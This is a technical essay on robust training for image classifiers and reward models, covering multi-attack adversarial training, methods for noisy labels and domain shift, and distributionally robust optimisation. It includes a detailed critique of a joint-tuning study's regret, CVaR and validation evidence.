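An attacker limited by the $\ell_\infty$ norm may change every pixel slightly, and one limited by the $\ell_1$ norm may change a few pixels a lot. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained one CIFAR-10 model against each kind of attack and another against both, using for each image whichever attack raised the loss more. They measured union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack considered, and the average of the accuracies under the separate attacks. The figures are in per cent:

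| Training | Union accuracy | Average over the two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Against $\ell_\infty$ only | 16.4 | 44.9 |
| Against $\ell_1$ only | 53.1 | 60.0 |
| Against both | 61.1 | 64.1 |
| The right specialist for each attack | at most 66.2 | 68.6 |

The last row shows the scores a single model would get if it matched each specialist on that specialist's own attack. The model trained against both attacks scores about 5 points lower on each measure.

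The last column is also the accuracy a developer should expect if they consider the two attacks equally likely. By that measure, training against both beats the better specialist by 4.1 points, and knowing the attack in advance would add another 4.5. So in this experiment, training against both loses about as much accuracy when the attack is known as it gains when the two attacks are equally likely. Across their experiments, Tramèr and Boneh usually found that combined training added 5 to 10 points of error compared with the specialists.

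Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh analyse a task with one strong feature, which usually equals the label (−1 or 1), and many weak features that lean slightly towards it. If there are 10,000 weak features and each leans by 0.02, their sum identifies the class about 98% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can reverse the lean of all the weak features but hardly affects the strong one. An attacker who may change the features by a total of 2 can reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this task can have an average error below 50% over the two attacks, so none does better than always giving the same answer. The conflict is evidently less severe on real images, and Tramèr and Boneh don't treat the proof as evidence that it is inevitable in practice.

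Broad coverage reduced accuracy much more on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many researchers consider easy. Separate models resisted $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks well, but a model trained against all three classified only about half of the images correctly under attack. Gradient masking was part of the reason. The model had learned to ignore small pixel values, which left the training attacks without a gradient to follow, so they missed harmful changes that gradient-free attacks found. Testing with only the training attacks would have made the broad model look robust.

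Protection against each of two attacks doesn't guarantee protection against a mixture of them. A CIFAR-10 model trained against $\ell_\infty$ noise and small rotations classified 65.7% of images correctly when the attacker had to choose one of the two, but only 56.0% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

### How far later methods have reduced the price

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) groups earlier methods by how they treat the attacks in each training step. Training on the strongest attack gives good union accuracy but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Averaging over the attacks reduces accuracy on unaltered images less but gives worse union accuracy. Picking one attack at random takes about as much computation as training against a single attack, and gives slightly better union accuracy than averaging but worse than training on the strongest attack.

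RAMP focuses on the two attacks that conflict most, usually $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. It trains on the stronger of the two and adds a penalty when the model's predictions under them differ. The penalty applies only to images the model still gets right under the first attack, and it discourages the model from losing protection it already has. RAMP also adds useful parts of the updates from ordinary training, which helps accuracy on unaltered images.

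On CIFAR-10, a RAMP model trained from scratch reached a union accuracy of 44.6% and classified 81.2% of unaltered images correctly. Fine-tuning an already robust model reached up to 53.3% union accuracy. Both union accuracies are lower than the 61.1% of Tramèr and Boneh because the test included a third norm, allowed $\ell_\infty$ changes twice as large and used a stronger set of attacks.

A more recent approach keeps specialists inside one model. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) train one network against $\ell_1$ attacks and another against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, then connect them by a curve through the space of network weights. Networks near either end of the curve resist that end's attack best, while $\ell_2$ robustness peaks in between. The method takes several networks from the curve, keeps a separate version of the most influential layers for each, and trains small routers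 to choose which version processes an input. It excludes extreme specialists because an attacker could otherwise steer an image to the specialist least able to handle it.

Union accuracy rose from 15.86% with the strongest earlier method to 18.23% with the new one on CIFAR-100, and from 37.52% to 39.65% on ImageNet-100. Both comparisons are with other broad methods, so they don't show how far the new method falls short of the specialists. The new CIFAR-100 model still fails on more than 80% of images when the attacker can choose the norm.

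Comparing such figures across papers requires care because *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union robustness" to mean the average of the accuracies under $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. A model with 50% accuracy under each has an average of 50%, but its true union accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, depending on how many of the same images both attacks succeed on.

### Measuring against a specialist for every attack

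Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, made the comparison with specialists the basis of their score. For each attack $P$, they trained a small network directly against it and used its accuracy as the reference:

$$\mathrm{CR}(h;P)=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of } h \text{ under } P}{\text{accuracy of the specialist for } P}$$

The score is a model's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's, so a model that is right on 45% of images where the specialist is right on 60% scores 75. The researchers tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The best average score was 67.76, or about two thirds of the specialists' accuracy. No model had a worst-case score above 3.30, so every model failed almost completely on at least one attack.

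None of the models had trained on all the attacks, so these scores partly reflect the difficulty of unfamiliar attacks. In that respect, they overstate how much performance is lost by covering many attacks. However, the specialists were small networks, and a larger specialist might have scored higher.

The three models with the best average scores had the same architecture. The top model was trained against three norms with additional data. The second, at 65.44, was trained against $\ell_2$ attacks alone, with a million synthetic images added. The third, at 63.54, used the top model's method without the additional data. A model trained against one type of attack with more data can therefore do slightly better on average than one trained against several types with less, even when most of the attacks are of types it wasn't trained against. Covering more attacks isn't necessarily a better use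 of resources than generating more training images.

Models specialized for one type of attack are less robust to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, under several norms. Average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points lower than accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks alone, and worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. Models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were consistently weakest against the $\ell_1$ attack.

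The effect of adding an attack to training also depends on which attack the developer expects. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks and measures how a few rounds of training against some of them change robustness to others. Training against norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, a category that includes natural-looking corruptions, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-limited ones. A developer who expects corruptions may therefore benefit from also training against norm-limited attacks, but adding semantic attacks may reduce the robustness needed by a developer who expects norm-limited ones.

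### Wrong labels and unseen domains

The methods so far all act on the inputs. Others address two kinds of shift, most simply by using a separate technique for each. *AugLoss*, for example, combines data augmentation with loss functions that tolerate wrong labels.

Wang, Liu and Plummer (2025) argue in *Noise-Aware Generalization* that simply combining techniques isn't enough when training data have wrong labels and come from several domains. Methods for noisy labels often mistake examples from an unusual domain for mislabelled ones, because both can have high losses. In an experiment with rotated digits, many mislabelled examples were about as far from the average of their assigned class as correctly labelled ones from another domain. Discarding every doubtful example would do harm, because the region where these two groups overlapped contained more than 20% of the examples that determined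 the boundaries between classes.

Their method, DL4ND, compares examples across domains. Suppose a collection contains photographs and sketches of lions and dogs, and someone has labelled a photograph of a sandy-coloured dog "lion". Among photographs, the colour makes the wrong label look plausible. Pencil sketches have no such colour, so a comparison with them has to rely on shape. DL4ND proceeds in four steps:

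1. It trains normally for a short time, before the model starts to memorise wrong labels.
2. It divides the examples into a low-loss and a high-loss group by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the losses.
3. It averages the features of the low-loss examples for each combination of class and domain.
4. It gives each high-loss example the label of the nearest average from a different domain, which may be the label it already had.

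On the rotated digits, with 30% of the labels flipped between similar-looking pairs such as 1 and 7, this step left 98.1% of the labels correct. A simpler version that compared examples within one domain and averaged over all of them left 75.7% correct. Accuracy on unseen rotations was 97.8% with DL4ND and 87.9% with the simpler version.

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues compared DL4ND with 12 specialised methods and 20 combinations of them on seven datasets with real or artificial label noise, and reported gains of up to 12.5%. Measuring accuracy on familiar domains comes close to testing the noisy-label methods on the failure they were built for, although training on several domains still puts them at a disadvantage. The methods for unseen domains had to learn from noisy labels, which most of them aren't designed to handle. The gains therefore don't show how much DL4ND would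 hurt performance for a developer who has clean labels and worries only about a new domain. When labels are clean, step 4 can only leave them alone or make them worse.

### Wrong labels and perturbed inputs

Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, cover two failures by changing only the loss function. Their family of losses has two parameters, and with the second at zero, the loss on an example with label $y$ is

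$$\ell_\beta=\sum_j p_j^{1+\beta}-\Big(1+\frac1\beta\Big)p_y^{\beta}+\frac1\beta$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. As $\beta$ approaches 0, this becomes the usual logarithmic loss. At $\beta=1$ it is the squared distance that the Brier score averages.

The losses differ in how strongly a badly fitting example affects training. Suppose a reward model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the label on one pair of responses and 0.05 to the label on another. Under the logarithmic loss, the second pair's gradient with respect to the score difference is 1.9 times as large as the first's. At $\beta=1$ it is only about 0.36 times as large, so the second label has little effect on training if it is wrong.

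Even when the data are clean, this protection also makes the model learn less from correct examples that it fits badly. Statisticians call this a loss of efficiency. Jana and Ghosh note that a larger $\beta$ gives more robustness and less efficiency, and that users typically avoid values above 1 because the loss of efficiency becomes severe.

rSDNet reportedly improved robustness to wrong labels and adversarial attacks on three image datasets, with competitive accuracy on clean data. These results don't establish that it matches adversarial training on perturbed inputs, the problem adversarial training is designed to address. rSDNet's theoretical guarantee concerns infinitesimal contamination of the inputs, whereas adversarial training prepares for the worst change within a chosen radius. A developer who knows an attacker's budget has reason to prefer adversarial training, which uses that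 information.

*Effective and Robust Adversarial Training against Data and Label Corruptions* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different combination, in which an attacker has subtly altered the training images and some labels are wrong. Its method, ERAT, picks a type of perturbation at random in each training step, so the developer doesn't have to know which type the attacker used. ERAT keeps the labels that agree best with the model's predictions and treats the other images as unlabelled.

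It also balances this selection across classes. In one CIFAR-10 example with 60% label noise, one class had 27,634 labels and the others had about 1,900 to 4,500 each. Selecting by agreement alone would have kept mostly labels from that large class.

A preliminary experiment without label noise shows that the type of perturbation matters. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit reached 79% and 75% accuracy on two datasets that an attacker had altered within an $\ell_\infty$ limit, but only 10% to 60% on four datasets with $\ell_2$ alterations. Training with an $\ell_2$ limit reached 77% to 81% on those four, but 41% and 13% on the first two. Choosing the wrong norm lowered accuracy by 19 to 67 points.

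When the type of alteration is known, a broad method should also be judged against these figures, which range from 75% to 81% accuracy. If it were 5 points less accurate, a developer would need to be between 74% and 93% sure of the norm, depending on the dataset, before choosing a specialist. Zhang and colleagues report that ERAT handles severe corruption, but beating other methods on mixed corruption wouldn't by itself show how close ERAT comes to the right specialist on a single type.

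### Wasserstein DRO with augmentation

DRO-Augment (Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis, 2025) combines W-DRO with data augmentation. In Hanselle and colleagues' terms, it changes both the reference distribution and the ambiguity set.

Their revised version tests similar pairs on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, where W-DRO had the lowest error of the single techniques. Adding vicinal noise reduced its error from 20.8% to 18.4%, and adding Mixup reduced it to 18.1%, so broader coverage did not reduce accuracy here. One reason may be that the corruptions include noise, blur and bad weather, and no single technique is perfectly suited to all of them. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the improvements are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs.

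### A known failure: Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a clearer case of a known failure. The developer knows that the background will mislead the model and has a label for each combination of bird and background. The revised version of the paper uses these labels for the group tilt, from $s=1$ (ERM) to $s=0$ (Group DRO). The figures are means over three runs, in per cent:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
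|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.6 | 91.0 |
| Group tilt, $s=0.75$ | 80.8 | 93.3 |
| Group tilt, $s=0.5$ | 81.7 | 93.6 |
| Group tilt, $s=0.25$ | 82.4 | 93.3 |
| Group tilt, $s=0$ | 79.7 | 93.1 |
| Usual solver for Group DRO, best step size | 81.4 | 92.8 |

Using the group labels raised worst-group accuracy by almost 6 points and didn't lower the average. The intermediate setting $s=0.25$ did better than $s=0$, but the difference was within the variation between runs, so it is unclear whether the wider choice of strengths offers any advantage over Group DRO.

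The original paper on Group DRO reported a worst-group accuracy of 91% on the same benchmark. Differences in tuning, rather than the use of a general procedure, can explain the gap of about 9 points. Hanselle and colleagues kept the learning rate, weight decay and image augmentation the same for every method, while the original researchers tuned such settings for each method. With the fixed settings, the usual solver for Group DRO reached only 82.3%, even when Hanselle's team kept the best model from each run instead of the last one.

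The tuning that the revised version left out may matter more than the choice among the methods it compared. If a developer spends the whole search budget on combinations of robustness techniques and leaves everything else at default values, a specialized method with well-tuned training settings could easily outperform the result. However, the search in the combined procedure could also include those settings.

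The experiment never adds vicinal noise, W-DRO or label smoothing to the group tilt, so someone who already has group labels can't tell from it whether broadening coverage with these methods would help, hurt or make no difference.

### Why a larger ambiguity set makes a model more cautious

Enlarging an ambiguity set can only make its worst case worse or leave it unchanged, so a DRO model must give up some performance on likely data to protect against unlikely data. In the extreme, a linear reward model trained with a large enough radius gives each response in every pair a probability of one half of being preferred. No change to the inputs can then increase the model's loss, but it also can't rank responses.

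Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, make this trade-off precise for Wasserstein DRO. They consider the excess loss, which is how much worse the trained model does in deployment than the best possible model would. Let $D$ be the Wasserstein distance between the training and deployment distributions and $r$ the radius of the ambiguity set. With high probability, the excess loss is at most

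$$\underbrace{L\cdot\max(0,\,D-r)}_{\text{shift outside the set}}+\underbrace{\Lambda_r}_{\text{price of caution}}+\ \text{terms that do not depend on } r$$

Here $L$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance, and $\Lambda_r$ is the most that the loss of the best model for the training distribution can rise within the set. As the radius grows, the first term falls, reaching zero once the set includes the deployment distribution, while the second stays the same or rises.

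In an invented example, the shift has size $D=2$, the constant $L$ is 5, and the price of caution is 2 per unit of radius:

| Radius | Shift outside the set | Price of caution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A developer who knows the size of the shift chooses a radius of 2. One who knows only that it is at most 5 needs a radius of 5 to be certain of covering it, but the resulting guarantee is no better than ERM's. These guarantees are upper limits on loss, so the actual losses may be lower and may rank differently. Still, the same reasoning suggests that when the shift is known, a combined method that adds an ambiguity set for labels increases the penalty for caution even if the labels are clean and there is no label shift to cover.

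Partial knowledge can also change which method is best. Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, which replaces the radius with a tolerated loss $\tau$. It looks for the model with the smallest $k$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le\tau+k\,W_1(Q,P_n)\quad\text{for every distribution } Q$$

The loss may exceed the tolerated level, but only in proportion to the distance from the training data. This protection applies at any distance. A higher $\tau$ makes the model less sensitive to shifts but allows a worse result on ordinary data.

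DRO works better when the size of the shift is known but its direction isn't, because the size directly sets its radius. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the shift is much larger than expected. Li and colleagues give the example of a company that stocks several locations and knows that demand will rise, but not by how much. When early orders were cheap and the company had greatly underestimated the rise, robust satisficing led to lower total costs than DRO. This advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and DRO had the lower costs once the company had overestimated the rise.

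### Training time

Broad coverage can also increase training time, depending on which techniques it includes. Label smoothing and the tilt add only simple operations to each training step, but the search for harmful perturbations is much slower. Training with three search steps takes about 50 minutes over the 120 passes through CIFAR-10 that Hanselle and colleagues use, compared with 14 for ERM.

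To cover several types of perturbation, the methods of Tramèr and Boneh run every attack on every image, so the computation grows linearly with the number of attacks. With three attacks of ten steps each, a training step needs about 31 gradient calculations, compared with 11 for a single attack. Picking one attack at random avoids the increase but protects less well.

The search over combinations usually takes far longer than any single training run. Half of the 32 combinations that the revised version tries on CIFAR-10 include W-DRO. If the other techniques add no time and ERM needs only one run, the whole search takes about 135 hours. Trying eight settings of W-DRO alone takes less than 7 hours. A developer who already knew that W-DRO was the right method could use the 135 hours for about 160 runs of it, and vary the learning rate and weight decay as well as the radius.

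## Did joint tuning match the best single method on tabular, image and preference data?

A developer who doesn't know which failure will occur needs a method that never does much worse than whichever specialised method turns out to be best. The first version of the paper by Hanselle and colleagues, from May 2026, tests joint tuning by this standard on ten datasets. Joint tuning's accuracy was at most about 0.9 percentage points below that of the best specialised method. That is a good result, but one specialised method did about as well on nine of the datasets, and the tenth is very noisy.

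### Ten datasets and nine methods

Seven of the datasets are tables from TableShift, a collection of yes-or-no prediction tasks whose test data differ from the training data in a known way. In the College task, for example, a model predicts whether a college has a low graduation rate, and the test set contains types of institution missing from the training set. The revised version of the paper has no tabular data, so these seven datasets are the only evidence on joint tuning for tables.

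Two more datasets, CelebA and Waterbirds, contain images. Hanselle and colleagues use CLIP, a large pre-trained network, to turn each photograph into a fixed list of numbers, then train a model on those lists rather than on the pixels. For the tenth dataset, HH-RLHF, they likewise train a small reward model on top of a frozen network. They train it on helpfulness comparisons and test it on harmlessness comparisons.

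The joint method is compared with eight baselines: ERM, vicinal noise, Mixup, label smoothing, label relaxation, W-DRO, KL-DRO and KL-DRO's optimistic counterpart. Each method gets 50 tuning trials per dataset. Because the preference experiment omits Mixup, the total is 89 searches and 4,450 trials for each measure, not counting repetitions. Frozen features make this many runs practical.

The fixed CLIP features also limit what the experiment can show, because none of the methods can change what CLIP extracts from a photograph. If CLIP represents the bird poorly and the background well, the model on top has only those features to use, whichever method trains it. This probably makes the methods' results more similar than they would be if each method could train the whole network.

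Hanselle and colleagues tune separately for each measure. For the accuracy results, they use validation accuracy to choose the strengths of the techniques and which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to keep. For the CVaR results, they make both choices again using validation CVaR.

### The case for a "reliable default"

Hanselle and colleagues conclude that joint tuning is a "reliable default". At its strongest, this means that someone who knows nothing about the coming failure can run one search and expect a result close to that of the best specialised method, whether the data are tables, photographs or judgments of chatbot responses. The claim allows for small losses on particular datasets.

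Matching the best specialised method is impressive because nobody knows in advance which method that is. Finding it by experiment would require tuning all eight baselines, which takes 400 trials at 50 each, while joint tuning takes 50 in total. A developer with only 50 trials could give each baseline about six.

A suitable test of the claim is regret, the gap between a method and the best method on the same dataset. If $A_m(d)$ is the accuracy of method $m$ on dataset $d$, then

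$$\mathrm{regret}_m(d)=\max_{m'}A_{m'}(d)-A_m(d)$$

A reliable default should have a low maximum regret over all datasets. Its average accuracy matters less, because a method with a good average can still fail badly on the dataset that resembles the developer's problem.

### Regret on shifted data

The first version's main accuracy tables give the following regrets on shifted test data, in percentage points:

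| | Joint tuning | KL-DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Largest regret on all ten datasets | 0.9 (Waterbirds) | 4.0 (preferences) |
| Largest regret without the preference data | 0.9 (Waterbirds) | 0.6 |

Judged by maximum regret across all ten datasets, joint tuning looks much safer than KL-DRO. This advantage depends on one dataset, because KL-DRO has the lower maximum regret when the preference data is excluded.

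The calculation leaves out label smoothing and label relaxation on College, and label relaxation on the hypertension data. Hanselle and colleagues say these results lie within one standard deviation. If any of the omitted results was the best on its dataset, both methods could have somewhat higher regret there than the table shows.

On the preference data, joint tuning reached an accuracy of 71.3%, 2.6 points above the best baseline. KL-DRO was only about 1.4 points below that baseline, so more than half of its regret comes from joint tuning's lead over the best baseline. A developer choosing among specialised methods would therefore have lost little by picking KL-DRO, even on its worst dataset.

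This comparison is a bit unfair to joint tuning, because it picks out KL-DRO after the results are known. Nobody had a strong reason beforehand to expect that reweighting difficult examples would do so well on tables and images, and the same kind of reweighting hardly helped in the revised version's experiments. KL-DRO is therefore a doubtful default too, since its low regret on nine datasets is due more to those datasets than to the method.

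On these nine datasets, KL-DRO was at most 0.6 points worse than the best single method. If preparing for the wrong failure usually lowered performance by 10 points, a combined method that always came within 0.9 points of the best would be excellent protection. But when the wrong choice loses only 0.6 points, the combined method can lose more than that. A convincing test of joint tuning needs datasets on which the specialised methods differ a lot and the best one changes from one dataset to the next.

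Missing columns are probably why the choice of method mattered so little on the tabular data. Liu and colleagues attributed most large accuracy drops on such data to a changed relation between inputs and labels, often because the table lacked an important column. None of the nine methods can supply a missing column. If that is also the main problem in the TableShift tasks, all the methods would lose accuracy for the same reason and perform similarly.

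### How firm is the preference result?

The comparison depends heavily on the preference data, so the uncertainty in those results matters. The best baseline had an accuracy of 68.7% with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. The joint method's lead of 2.6 points is less than half that standard deviation.

A lead smaller than the standard deviation can still be real if there are enough runs to average over. If the joint method's runs vary as much as the baseline's, the standard error of the difference after $n$ runs of each is

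$$5.6\times\sqrt{2/n}$$

With five runs of each method, the 2.6-point lead has a standard error of 3.5 points. Hanselle and colleagues would need about 37 runs of each for the lead to be twice its standard error.

Noise also inflates regret, because regret is measured from the highest score, which partly reflects luck. If eight equally accurate methods each had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across runs and were each averaged over five runs, the highest average would typically be about 3.6 points above their true accuracy. A typical method would therefore appear to have a regret of about 3.6 points. KL-DRO's regret of 4.0 would not be surprising under these conditions.

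A spread of 5.6 points is large for a small model on fixed features. One explanation is that the helpfulness comparisons contain little information about harmlessness, so many reward models fit them about equally well, and random differences in training determine how each model judges a dangerous request. If so, more precise averages would make the comparison between methods clearer, but a developer who trains a single reward model would still face most of this variation.

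The frozen network raises a different problem because it was itself trained on HH-RLHF. The revised version names the network that produces its embeddings, and the first version presumably uses the same one. The network's public description, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, lists HH-RLHF among the four datasets used to train it as a reward model. Hanselle and colleagues acknowledge in the revised version that the shift from helpfulness to harmlessness therefore affects the data for the small model on top but not the representation underneath.

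This makes the task easier than the deployment problem it represents. The network was already trained on harmlessness judgments, so its 1,024 numbers probably contain much of what a model needs to predict them. The small model on top only has to keep using that information while it learns about helpfulness. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness. A developer whose users bring a new kind of prompt can't count on having a network already trained on similar judgments.

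The choice of network may also matter more than the choice of robustness method. OpenAssistant reports 69.25% accuracy on Anthropic's validation comparisons for this network and 55.62% for an earlier release based on the same architecture. This 13.6-point difference is about five times the joint method's lead over the best baseline. A network's accuracy as a complete reward model is not the same as the quality of its embeddings, but the difference suggests that a developer with a limited budget should compare a few networks before comparing many robustness techniques.

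### The CVaR gains and the number 0.693

Joint tuning also did well on CVaR, the average loss on the worst 10% of examples. On the preference data, its CVaR was 0.695, compared with 0.906 for ERM and 0.697 for KL-DRO. On CelebA, it was 0.697.

These numbers are suspiciously close to $\ln 2\approx0.693$, the CVaR of a classifier that predicts 50% probability on every example. On the preference data, such a classifier would beat all of these methods, improving on ERM by 0.213, compared with 0.211 for joint tuning.

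For the preference data, the arithmetic allows a fairly strong inference about the model behind the figure. Even when Hanselle and colleagues tuned for accuracy, the joint method got 28.7% of the pairs wrong. The model tuned for CVaR presumably made at least as many mistakes, so the worst tenth of its predictions consists entirely of mistakes. An average loss of 0.695 on these corresponds to a probability of

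$$e^{-0.695}\approx0.499$$

for the response that people chose. In other words, when this model was most confidently wrong, it gave the wrong response a probability of only about 50.1%.

Nearly all the model's predictions are probably close to fifty-fifty. The model could in theory still be confident about the pairs it gets right, but this is much less likely, because it would have to be confident almost only when it was right, on a kind of comparison it had never trained on. The same model's Brier score could confirm this inference if it were close to 0.5.

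Such a model can still rank responses correctly if the better response usually gets the slightly higher score. Suppose an ordinary reward model scores the wrong response 3 points above the right one, for a loss of 3.05. Dividing all its scores by 1,000 reduces the lead to 0.003 and the loss to 0.695. The ranking of every pair stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. A developer could therefore get a CVaR close to that of joint tuning by rescaling the scores of an ERM model, without any robust training.

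### How pessimism can lead to fifty-fifty predictions

KL-DRO can produce this kind of caution when labels are unreliable. Imagine a set of pairs that a reward model can't tell apart, in which annotators preferred the longer response 70% of the time. The model has to assign one probability $p$ to the longer response in all of them. Minimising the KL-DRO loss at temperature $\tau$ gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{\tau/(1+\tau)}$$

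As $\tau$ falls, the method becomes more pessimistic and the exponent approaches zero, which moves $p$ towards one half:

| Temperature | Probability of the longer response | Average loss | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt (ERM) | 0.700 | 0.611 | 1.204 |
| $\tau=1$ | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.927 |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 0.519 | 0.678 | 0.732 |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 0.502 | 0.691 | 0.697 |

All four models rank the longer response higher and are right 70% of the time. ERM gives the correct probability and has the lowest average loss, but it has the worst CVaR because its loss is 1.204 on each of the 30% of pairs with the opposite label. The most pessimistic model has the best CVaR, but its predictions reveal almost nothing about how often annotators prefer the longer response.

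The example is invented, and the actual models may have reached their low CVaR in another way. Heavy label smoothing also pulls predictions towards one half. An early checkpoint might have the same effect, since a network often starts out with nearly equal scores for all responses. However, ERM could also choose among its own checkpoints, and its CVaR was still 0.906. Joint tuning can combine all of these, so if validation CVaR favours predictions near one half, it has more ways to find a model that makes them.

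The inference is weaker on CelebA. The figure of 0.693 is a lower limit only for a model that gets at least a tenth of the examples wrong, and a good image classifier may make fewer mistakes. Suppose it gets 5% wrong and gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 on those images, for a loss of 1.2. The other half of the worst tenth could be correct answers with a probability of about 0.83 and a loss of 0.19. The CVaR would then also be about 0.697, although the model is far from answering fifty-fifty. Two datasets with values so close to $\ln 2$ make coincidence less likely, but the CelebA figure alone is inconclusive.

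### One method, several models

Hanselle and colleagues tune for each measure separately, so the joint method's 71.3% accuracy and its CVaR of 0.695 on the preference data may come from different models. Tuning for accuracy could select mild techniques and a late checkpoint, while tuning for CVaR could select a strong pessimistic tilt. The selected settings do differ between measures.

Tuning separately for each measure is a legitimate way to find out how well a method can do on each one, and it doesn't favour joint tuning by design because the baselines get the same treatment. But a developer normally deploys one model and wants to know how it does on every measure. The accuracy-tuned model may make confident mistakes, and the CVaR-tuned model may have lower accuracy than 71.3%. Showing that joint tuning is a reliable default for both measures at once would require choosing one model and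 reporting its accuracy, Brier score and CVaR.

How much this matters depends on the use. If a reward model only has to pick the better of two responses, nearly equal scores do no harm as long as their order is right. But if a developer wants to send uncertain comparisons to a human reviewer, a model that puts almost everything at 50% is no practical help in choosing which ones to send.

### Did the tuning budget drive the result?

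A method with more settings could look better just because researchers tried more versions of it, so Hanselle and colleagues gave every method 50 trials. They also analysed the tuning budget over these trials and concluded that it didn't drive their result.

An equal number of trials, if anything, puts joint tuning at a disadvantage, because its search has to divide them among many combinations of techniques. Joint tuning still stayed within 0.9 points of the best method, which is probably the strongest evidence in its favour.

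Even with equal budgets, KL-DRO's optimistic counterpart may have performed worse than it could have because its temperature had an upper limit. The joint method could get around a similar limit by relying on other techniques. This possible disadvantage doesn't affect the comparison with KL-DRO.

Joint tuning takes 350 fewer trials than fully tuning all eight baselines, but no fewer than tuning KL-DRO alone. Any trial that includes a search for harmful input changes also takes longer. Joint tuning therefore saves effort only for a developer who would otherwise have tried many methods.

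### The missing specialist

Hanselle and colleagues acknowledge that the first version doesn't include Group DRO. This is a serious gap for Waterbirds and CelebA, which researchers commonly use to study models that fail on a minority group, because Group DRO is an obvious method to try when the groups are known. The "best single method" on these datasets is therefore only the best of eight that don't use group labels.

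Adding Group DRO could raise the joint method's regret, which is already largest on Waterbirds, at 0.9 points. In the revised version's Waterbirds experiments, using the group labels raised average accuracy by up to 2.6 points. Those experiments trained a whole network on the photographs, so the gain may differ with frozen CLIP features, but a similar gain over the first version's methods would be large compared with the current regret.

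A joint search could also include Group DRO and might then find the same improvement. That would require group labels, and a developer who has them already knows something about which failure to expect.

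## Does the advantage survive without validation data from the shift?

Joint tuning can adjust only for failures that appear in its validation data. In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Hanselle and colleagues ran the same joint search with different kinds of validation data. The search made fewer errors than one well-chosen technique when the validation data was shifted, but more when it was ordinary.

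### Choosing settings requires an assumption

Researchers in domain generalisation, who train a model on several environments and test it on a new one, met this problem years earlier. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that choosing settings is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They considered an algorithm incomplete without a way to choose its settings. Joint tuning makes the choice of method a setting too, so it depends even more on such an assumption.

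Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of choosing a model. Ordinary validation pools held-out examples from all the training environments and assumes the new environment resembles them. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all the environments but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each. It assumes the old and new environments come from a common population. The third uses labelled examples from the test environment itself, and they accept it only as a reference.

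Their study covered nine algorithms and seven image datasets, with 20 random settings per algorithm and test environment, and trained 45,900 networks. Whichever rule chose the settings, no algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. On one dataset, though, the rule made a large difference to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every environment. That should help on Colored MNIST, where the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes between environments. Accuracies are in per cent:

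| Validation data | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, other six datasets | IRM, other six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments, pooled | 52.0 | 51.8 | 69.5 | 68.4 |
| Each training environment left out in turn | 34.2 | 36.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Test environment | 58.5 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 69.0 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM scored no better than ERM with ordinary validation, but 11.7 points higher than ERM with validation data from the test environment. All three model-selection rules chose from the same trained models, so ordinary validation had good IRM models available and failed to select them. On the other six datasets, the choice of rule changed the averages by about two points at most.

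### Validating on other environments

A developer without data from the coming shift may still have data from other shifts. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* recommends leave-one-domain-out validation for setting the size of an ambiguity set when the deployment environment is unknown. This method tests the model on a domain it was not trained on, as deployment would, but the evidence for it on natural environments is weak. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ERM's average accuracy was about 3 points lower with leave-one-domain-out validation than with ordinary validation. Without Colored MNIST, the gap shrinks to 0.8 points.

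Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested the idea more carefully. He used two datasets to develop a selection rule, fixed it, and then applied it to 14 target environments from two new datasets. The rule takes 64 settings of an image network, keeps the 16 that do best on ordinary validation data, and picks the one with the best and most even results on left-out environments. Compared with ordinary validation alone, it raised class-averaged accuracy by 0.10 points (95% interval −0.69 to 0.96). Accuracy rose in five environments and fell in nine. In all 14, the chosen setting scored better on the left-out environments than the one ordinary validation chose, but this improvement mostly didn't carry over to the target.

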